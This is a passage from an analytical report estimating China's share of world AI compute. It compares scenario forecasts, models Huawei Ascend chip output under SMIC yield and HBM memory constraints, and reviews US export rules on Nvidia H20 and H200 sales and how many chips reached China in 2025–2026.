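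*AI 2027* has Huawei adding 800,000 H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, about 5 percent of the world total Dean projects for that year. If Huawei makes only 4 or 5 percent as much as Nvidia, its share of world additions must be smaller still, because Nvidia is only one of several suppliers. On this evidence, *AI 2027* overestimates Huawei's additions, and imports or smuggling would have to cover the shortfall for China to reach 12 percent.

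OpenAI's scenarios contain even less to check. OpenAI's *The Prompt* (2025), a series from the company, summarises them as four possible futures, some led by the United States and some by China. Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team, in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, builds them on two variables, compute capacity and how widely people adopt AI, and looks about two years ahead. He gives no share for China and no size for the gap. Compute simply goes one way or the other:

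| OpenAI's scenario | What happens to compute | Who leads in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| America's AI Century | the United States clears its bottlenecks and expands massively | United States |
| Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | looser export controls and Chinese breakthroughs help China to lead in chips | China |
| The US Standard | China builds up compute while American construction slows | United States |
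| China's AI+ World | the United States keeps expanding | China gains steadily |

In the last two scenarios, the country that does better on compute does worse on adoption. In *AI 2027*, compute largely decides the race. Whether China's share is 10 or 15 percent therefore matters less in OpenAI's framework than in *AI 2027*.

OpenAI has an interest here too. *AI Global Scenario-Planning* lists power shortages and slow permits among the main risks to the American lead, and easing either would help OpenAI build data centers. OpenAI focuses on how fast the United States can expand, while Anthropic focuses on how far the United States can hold China back, though either would lower China's share.

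### Which figures are independent

*Europe 2031*, which a different group published a year or so after *Why America Wins*, uses the same 15 percent. It took the number from the AI Futures Project and also based its projection of world compute largely on that group's 2025 forecast. The agreement between the two scenarios therefore adds almost no evidence for the number.

*Europe 2031* is mainly about Europe, for which it uses its own database of data centres. It openly credits its figure for China to others, which is reasonable, but later readers may mistake that figure for a second independent estimate. The same applies to Anthropic's numbers, which come from outside studies and add no new evidence.

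Epoch AI's ownership data, the source of the 11 percent, are the only clearly separate evidence in these scenarios. Epoch AI isn't wholly independent of the AI Futures Project, since Dean used Epoch AI's historical growth rate for chip performance in 2025, but that affects his world total much more than his share for China.

| Scenario | Published | Figure for China | Unit | Year it applies to | Source of the figure |
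|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 12% | H100e | mid-2026 | the AI Futures Project's own estimate |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | up to 1.5% of China's own compute hidden from inspectors | share of existing chips | after the 2029 deal | the AI Futures Project's own estimate |
| *Europe 2031* | 2026 | 11% | gigawatts | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| *Europe 2031*, default | 2026 | 15% | gigawatts | 2031 | AI Futures Project |
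| *Europe 2031*, epilogue | 2026 | about 13.5% | gigawatts | 2031 | the default figure, less 1.5 points |
| Anthropic's *2028*, tighter controls | May 2026 | no share; the United States has about 11 times as much | none given | none given | an outside study |
| Anthropic's *2028*, no action | May 2026 | no share or ratio | none | 2028 | none |
| OpenAI's four scenarios | 2025 | no share or ratio | none | about two years ahead | none |

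## Chips designed and made in China

In *AI 2027*, Huawei supplies more than half of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on contract manufacturers to make them, mainly China's SMIC since Huawei lost access to TSMC. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes Ascend production figures, so analysts estimate them from supply-chain information.

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then joins one or two working dies to several stacks of memory to make a finished chip. Whichever part runs short sets the limit:

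finished chips = the smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Multiplying the number of finished chips by their performance relative to the H100 then gives the output in H100e.

Packaging also ruins some chips. Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, assumes that a fifth of them fail at this stage.

### Wafers and dies

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its most advanced production lines in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that are usable, is below 50 percent, compared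 with 90 percent at TSMC.

If SMIC gave 5 percent of its 2026 capacity to the 910C, that would be 36,000 wafers a year, with room for 2.9 million dies. At a yield of 40 percent, 1.15 million dies would work, enough for about 575,000 two-die chips before packaging losses. A third of SMIC's capacity would be enough for 3.8 million chips.

The yield could be much lower than 40 percent, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives a yield of 18 percent for the 910C's dies. At that yield, a third of SMIC's capacity would be enough for 1.7 million chips.

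This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the lower speed as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling. The 950's smaller dies are a sensible response to poor yields. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and at the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, a wafer would produce about 50 usable dies of that size, compared with 14 for the 910C. Each 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's performance, so Huawei would still get more than twice as much compute from each wafer.

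### The dies from Taiwan

Until 2025, most of Huawei's dies came from TSMC through proxy fabrication, in which a front company orders chips for a customer the manufacturer isn't allowed to serve. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a Chinese firm called Sophgo and got 2.9 million dies from them. That was enough for 800,000 of the older 910B, which has one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had taken apart chips of both kinds and found TSMC dies in every one.

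In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. Their production figures make this plausible. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. That would leave at most a few hundred thousand of the original 2.9 million, plus one for every die that SMIC supplied in those years.

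Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile during 2026. No public count confirms this, but Taiwanese dies can't account for much of this year's production, so SMIC must be making most of the dies.

Huawei may still be getting TSMC wafers through another intermediary, according to a rumour that Patel and colleagues mention but couldn't verify. They also believe that Huawei has its network switches and server processors made at TSMC, which would free SMIC's production lines for AI chips.

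### Why memory is the limit

An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making HBM involves thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking them and connecting the layers, and China has little experience of doing this in volume. Ascend chips have mostly used South Korean memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month between the announcement of the rules and the compliance deadline.

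To estimate how much of the memory stockpile was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei has made since late 2024, and allows for packaging failures. The remainder was enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory probably went into some of the 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile unused.

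The smuggling estimate is much weaker than the rest. The controls cover HBM sold separately, but a company could still export it attached to a sufficiently weak processor. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which Faraday, a Taiwanese design firm, had Samsung memory packaged with a cheap processor so that Chinese buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. They later concluded that the scheme had stopped. Epoch AI infers the quantity smuggled from unusually high revenue at Faraday and at Samsung's distributor, and calls the result highly speculative.

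Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but they expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 with only Chinese HBM. They also point out that during trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

China's best hope of replacing the Korean supply is CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory. CXMT already processes more than 250,000 wafers a month, but it has to install new equipment before it can use much of that capacity for HBM. Epoch AI uses these estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work:

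| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM, per month | Huawei's assumed share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese chip designers need HBM too. CXMT also reaches the 30,000 only in December 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Adjusting for competition and timing cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

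Recent news suggests that the shortage is real and that CXMT may be running late. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its new HBM chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it.

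### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by making a version of the 950 that doesn't need HBM. This chip, the 950PR, probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, where bandwidth matters less. The 950DT has the same processor with HBM, and Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026.

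Epoch AI estimates how many chips each supply of memory could support. It compares the chips using FP8, an 8-bit number format. The 910C doesn't natively support FP8, so the table below uses 16-bit ratings for the 910C and 8-bit ratings for the 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
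| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e; the small difference comes from rounding and the exact rating of the 910C. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much compute. At the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, Huawei's compute could be as much as 6 percent of Nvidia's.

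These numbers probably overstate Huawei's compute, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and its customers get less out of each chip. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

The estimate is weakest for the second half of the year. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second to reach 1.5 million. Part of that increase depends on the 950DT, which needs Chinese HBM that was still scarce in November. Without the 240,000 chips that need this memory, Huawei's total would be about 750,000 H100e.

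### From 4 percent to 1 percent

Epoch AI also calculates that Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. This estimate excludes the Korean stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR, which are all included in the 4 percent figure for 2026. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei makes about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or half a percent of Nvidia's output, so its output would rise relative to Nvidia's by 2028.

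In absolute terms, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold by 2028, to 1 million H100e a year. Nvidia's would grow fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Epoch AI splits the gap between them into two parts:

2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

As CXMT expands, memory becomes less of a problem, and the weakness of Huawei's processors matters more. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processor dies, but the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

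The 2028 figure depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its chips. Epoch AI assumes that year's main chip will have 256 gigabytes, though Nvidia originally planned a terabyte. If Nvidia used more memory per chip, it could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and Huawei's share would be higher. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of H100e, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would already be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

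Huawei's output would also be higher if it kept making chips without HBM. Another 750,000 in 2028, each twice as fast as the 950PR, would add about 760,000 H100e and bring its output to nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in Huawei's published plans, although a long HBM shortage could change those plans. Smuggled HBM could in principle add more. Ten times the domestic supply would raise Huawei's output to 11 percent of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI considers that implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

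### Other forecasts

The Council on Foreign Relations uses a simpler method, multiplying an assumed number of chips for each year by the performance in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Its figures of 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 come from its aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The median case has half as many chips each year and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

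The aggressive case for 2025 was probably right. It was double the highest public estimate the Council had found and four times the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends that year. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between the Council's two cases. The table converts the forecasts for 2026 into H100e with the same performance figures as before:

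| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | 190,000 to 230,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 1 million | 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.3 million |

Huawei exceeded the lowest forecast within six months. Patel and colleagues were probably right about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then planned to use slower memory in half of the chips it would make in 2026.

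The most optimistic forecasts come from financial analysts. In *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, Zuhair reports the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that Chinese companies could make more AI chips than China needs by 2028. Bernstein expects them to overcome their supply problems, including with HBM, and expects Huawei to have half of the Chinese market in 2026. IDC put Huawei's share at 28 percent for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an even larger shift away from Nvidia and AMD.

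Forecasts of this kind are compatible with Epoch AI's, because a share of the Chinese market is different from a share of world compute. If the US or Chinese government blocked every foreign chip, Chinese companies would have 100 percent of the market without making any more chips. Bernstein's claim about 2028 is harder to accept, because it requires either much more HBM than CXMT seems likely to produce or fairly modest Chinese demand.

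Epoch AI sketches an optimistic case for 2030 in which China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### IDC's shipment counts

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 are the best check on all these models, because they count shipments instead of inferring them from parts. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives a total of 2.008 million accelerators in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) breaks the market down by company:

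| Company | Share of units | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nvidia's shipments were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. These are counts of chips, so they don't establish that Huawei had almost caught up in computing power.

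At 0.51 to 0.76 H100e each, Huawei's 572,000 chips total 290,000 to 430,000 H100e. The range for Nvidia is far wider because IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, which have about a sixth of the H200's processing performance, they would total 110,000 H100e. If they were all H200s, they would total about 680,000. Nvidia's 34 percent of units could therefore represent anywhere from about a quarter of Huawei's compute to more than twice as much.

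By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes more than 11 million H100e in an average half-year. Huawei's 28 percent share of the Chinese market equaled only 3 or 4 percent of that output.

### The CloudMatrix objection

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, some readers objected that Dean had left Chinese factories out of his production model. They argued that Chinese chips deserved a proper forecast of their own if Huawei could build systems like the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work on one model together. Patel and colleagues calculate that the system has almost twice the computing performance and 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. It also needs about four times the power.

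Dean replied that the supplement had included domestic production in its estimate of China's compute. CloudMatrix didn't change the conclusion, Dean said, because it was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much. The AI Futures Project added that its count for China already included Huawei chips with Taiwanese dies. It didn't expect China to make significant numbers of fully domestic chips before the early 2030s.

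Dean's conclusion has held up well. CloudMatrix showed that Huawei could connect weak chips effectively, but it didn't give Huawei any more of them. Dean also predicted that Chinese chips would be about three years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI now estimates the lag at three to four years. Both gaps he relied on have probably widened. The Council on Foreign Relations found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, at which Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. At Huawei's September asking price of $37,000, the B300 does about six times as many.

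His reasoning was weaker than his conclusion, because he treated money as the main constraint when the main constraint has been memory. The price increases for Ascends suggest that extra spending by Chinese companies in 2026 would mostly have raised prices further. The spending gap is also partly a result of the chip shortage, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody can sell them.

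The readers were right that China needed its own production model, although such a model would have supported Dean's case. Huawei's output grew from about 550,000 H100e in 2025 to perhaps 880,000 in 2026, a factor of 1.6, while Dean had world production growing by a factor of 2.3 over the same period. The AI Futures Project was too pessimistic about domestic chips, since Huawei's 950PR seems to have Chinese dies and memory and was already in volume production in early 2026.

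*AI 2027* came close to the amount of compute Huawei added between mid-2025 and mid-2026, because it overestimated the number of chips and underestimated the performance of each. It has Huawei adding 2 million 910Cs at 0.4 H100e each, for a total of 800,000 H100e. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it shipped about 500,000 in the second half of that year. It shipped another 572,000 in the next six months, which brings the total to just over half the scenario's number. Apart from a minority of older 910Bs, each chip was worth 0.5 to 0.76 H100e on paper, for a total of between 630,000 and 780,000 H100e.

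The larger error was in the world total. Dean projected that all manufacturers together would produce 25 million H100e in 2026, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million. Huawei's share of world output is therefore smaller than *AI 2027* implies, even though the scenario was roughly right about how much Huawei would produce.

### A range for 2026

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the compute in Chinese-designed chips, which would make the national total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100e. IDC's counts suggest a lower figure, since Huawei shipped about 60 percent of the accelerators from the five Chinese companies with published shares, but the other companies' chips may be weaker on average.

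A reasonable range for the compute added by Chinese-designed chips in 2026 is 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e. The low end assumes that Huawei ships no more in the second half of the year than in the first, which would add about 660,000 H100e, and that it accounts for 80 percent of domestic production. The high end assumes that Huawei reaches Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 but accounts for only 60 percent of production. About 500,000 H100e of Huawei's total would come from chips whose memory Chinese companies could have made, and the rest depends on Korean HBM that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled.

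## Legal chip sales and the policy changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling even its weak H20 chip to China. Eight months later it agreed to let the company sell the H200 there, which is more than six times as fast. Some forecasters then expected legal H200 imports to add more compute to China in 2026 than Chinese factories would. But by November 2026 probably only 50,000 to 100,000 H200s had reached the mainland, mainly because the Chinese government wouldn't let more in. Those chips raised China's share of world compute by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, while the forecasts implied a rise of roughly 2 to 5 points.

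### The rules from April 2025 to November 2026

| Date | US policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20, and sales stop | |
| August 2025 | the Trump administration clears H20 sales | |
| September 2025 | | regulators ban purchases of the H20 |
| November 2025 | President Trump refuses to allow a weakened version of Nvidia's newest chips | |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved customers | |
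| January 2026 | the Bureau of Industry and Security starts reviewing H200 licences case by case | |
| May 2026 | news emerges that ten Chinese companies have US approval to buy H200s | |
| July 2026 | | officials reportedly offer some companies permission to buy limited numbers of H200s |
| November 2026 | a new rule restricts sales and services through third countries; Nvidia stops shipping H200s | large-scale H200 imports still lack approval |

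In early 2025 the H20 was the strongest American AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The Bureau stopped the sales with an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The administration later agreed to license the H20 in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Beijing imposed its ban within weeks. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the sales, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that China would rather have its companies buy domestic chips, even ones that trail the world's best.

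Nvidia also hoped to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the B30A would reportedly have half the performance of the flagship B300 for about half the price. A Chinese company could therefore match an American data centre by buying twice as many chips, at a total cost only about 20 percent higher. Trump rejected the B30A but allowed sales of the H200, from the previous generation, Hopper. The same think tank calculated that matching an American training system with H200s would cost about 50 percent more.

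TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. To collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips, the administration had Nvidia send them through the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Bureau's January rule also limited export volume. For each type of chip, the total processing performance that a company exports to China can't exceed half of what it has sold to US customers. By one estimate, Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would put the limit at about 1 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates the limit at just under 1 million, more than twice China's comparable production.

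Licensing in Washington was probably not the main obstacle after that. The ten approved companies included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the largest likely buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The Bureau was stricter with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, stating on 31 May that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which such subsidiaries might have bought Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump officials disputed whether the gap existed. Any chips bought this way would raise China's share of compute by ownership but not by location.

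In November the Bureau issued an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has responded to public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November and makes these changes:

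- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls, which should make proxy fabrication harder.

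These provisions mainly affect indirect routes to China, but direct sales ended in the same week. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

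### What forecasters expected

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which opposed both sales, estimated how they would change the American lead in compute produced in 2026. It used B300-equivalents, or B300e, which measure compute in units of one Nvidia B300. IFP expected American designers to produce chips worth 6.89 million B300e that year, equal to 26.1 million H100e, and Chinese designers to produce 167,000 B300e. It assumed that the United States would get three quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China and that partner countries would get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American lead would be:

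(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 times

IFP gives leads instead of shares, but its assumptions make the conversion easy. Partner countries get a third as much as the United States, so:

China's share of yearly additions = 1 ÷ (1 + lead + lead ÷ 3)

A 31-fold lead gives China 2.4 percent. The table converts the other cases in the same way.

| Case for 2026 | Chips that go to China | American lead | China's share of additions |
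|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | none | 31 times | 2% |
| Smuggling only | 4% of planned American output | 11 to 12 times | 6% |
| B30A, conservative | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times | 16 to 18% |
| B30A, baseline | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 24 to 30% |
| B30A and rival chips, aggressive | 45% of all planned American output | from 1.6 times to slightly behind China | 32 to 45% |
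| Unlimited H200s, 8-bit performance | less compute for the same money | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 16 to 37% |
| Unlimited H200s, with full American use of 4-bit | less compute for the same money | 2.1 to 6.7 times | 10 to 26% |

The 26 percent in the conservative case is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. For the baseline case, IFP looked at chipmaking equipment, where several foreign suppliers made well over 40 percent of their sales to China in 2024 while Chinese companies were stockpiling. The ranges for the B30A depend on whether factories can make extra chips for China. If they can't, every chip China buys is one fewer for everyone else, and the American lead shrinks further.

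The H200 cases come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). They assume that China would spend the same amount as on B30As but get only 70 percent as much compute, because the H200 is less cost-effective for training. Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which the H200 and Huawei's chips can't, so the American lead would be larger if developers learned to train and run their models that way. IFP had found no evidence of developers doing this at scale. (The paper's summary gives 1.2 instead of 1.3 for the lowest lead.)

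IFP also expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if Washington set no limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This fits the conservative case. Nvidia's planned output for 2026 was 4.34 million B300e, and a B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H200:

4.34 million × 26% × 70% × 2.5 ≈ 2 million H200s

IFP probably underestimated Chinese production. If Chinese designers add 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e in 2026, China gets 3 to 5 percent of the year's new compute without importing anything. IFP's assumptions about the Chinese government are a bigger problem. It modelled up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies for H200 purchases and expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to end soon or shrink, since domestic chips couldn't meet demand.

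The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast what China would actually acquire in 2026, whereas those cases describe what could happen under different export policies. His central estimate was about 320,000 B300e, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. For comparison, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, alone was due to house more than 300,000. The forecast covers only chips that Chinese companies acquire, not ones they rent.

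The table converts his estimate at 3.8 H100e per B300e, the ratio of the two chips' total processing performance. *AI 2027* uses almost the same ratio, counting a GB300, which has two B300-class processors, as 7.5 H100e.

| Source | Part of the total | B300e | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia H200s | about 60% | 190,000 | 730,000 |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | about 25% | 80,000 | 300,000 |
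| Smuggled chips and Ascends from proxy fabrication | the remainder | 50,000 | 180,000 |
| All | | 320,000 | 1.2 million |

With a conversion factor of 3.8, the 90 percent interval becomes 570,000 to 2.3 million H100e. That factor fully counts the B300's 4-bit mode. In 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI uses, the factor is about 2.5 and the total is 800,000 H100e.

Grunewald's forecast was much lower than IFP's cases with unlimited exports. Combined with IFP's figure for world production, it implies that China would get about 4.5 percent of the compute added in 2026, or 8.5 percent at the top of his range. He called his estimates quite rough and expected domestic production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT made more high-bandwidth memory.

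### What reached China

H20 deliveries are the easiest to estimate. IFP cites an estimate that Nvidia produced 1 million H20s in 2024. For 2025, it divides $5.25 billion of sales by a price of $11,500 and gets about 460,000. The sales figure covers only the first two quarters of Nvidia's financial year, which begins around the start of February, so it misses January. It also includes any H20s sold outside China. Few H20s can have reached China later in the year, because Beijing banned purchases only a month after Washington cleared them.

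Each H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. The H20s of 2025 added only about 70,000 H100e. Even allowing for their strength in inference, they raised China's share of world compute only slightly.

The best evidence of H200 sales is that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Nvidia didn't say how many chips it sold. IFP's price comparisons imply about $30,000 per H200, and the paper on the B30A reports prices of $40,000 to $55,000 for single cards in May 2025. At these prices, the sales would amount to between 44,000 and 80,000 chips.

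Reuters reporting suggests a similar number. Several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries. A range of 50,000 to 100,000 H200s on the mainland by November is therefore reasonable, although Nvidia could have delivered more in earlier quarters.

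Two people told Reuters that a much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were still in storage in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia might have booked most of the sales earlier, or it might not yet have counted the chips as sold. The estimate could also be too high, since it rests on two anonymous sources. Until someone explains the difference, the Hong Kong figure is less reliable than Nvidia's reported revenue.

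Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That works out to about $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. These prices would make little sense if companies could freely import the 600,000 chips.

Beijing's policy was a compromise. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a debate inside China in which one camp argues that the country should buy the most advanced chips it can get or fall further behind the United States. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 H200s, a fifth of what the US rule would have allowed.

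Weaker Nvidia chips may add more compute than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export limits, according to AsiaOne. If each card were as fast as an H20, the order would be worth about 450,000 H100e, several times as much as the H200s that have arrived. The order could add less if the cards are slower or if Beijing blocks them, as it blocked another weakened Nvidia card in 2025.

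Cards of this kind may also explain why IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China in the first half of 2026, when few H200s had arrived. The same data imply about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025, more than twice IFP's estimate of H20 sales for that whole year. IDC must therefore have counted other products too, and the 678,000 chips probably amount to not much more than 100,000 H100e.

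### The effect on China's share

An H200 counts as about one H100e, so the number of H200s roughly equals their compute in H100e. The table compares deliveries and forecasts with a world stock of 40 million H100e, which is Dean's projection for the end of 2026. The actual stock is probably larger, which would make every effect smaller.

| H200s | Number | Addition to China's share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
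| On the mainland by November 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.25 points |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | under 200,000 | under 0.5 points |
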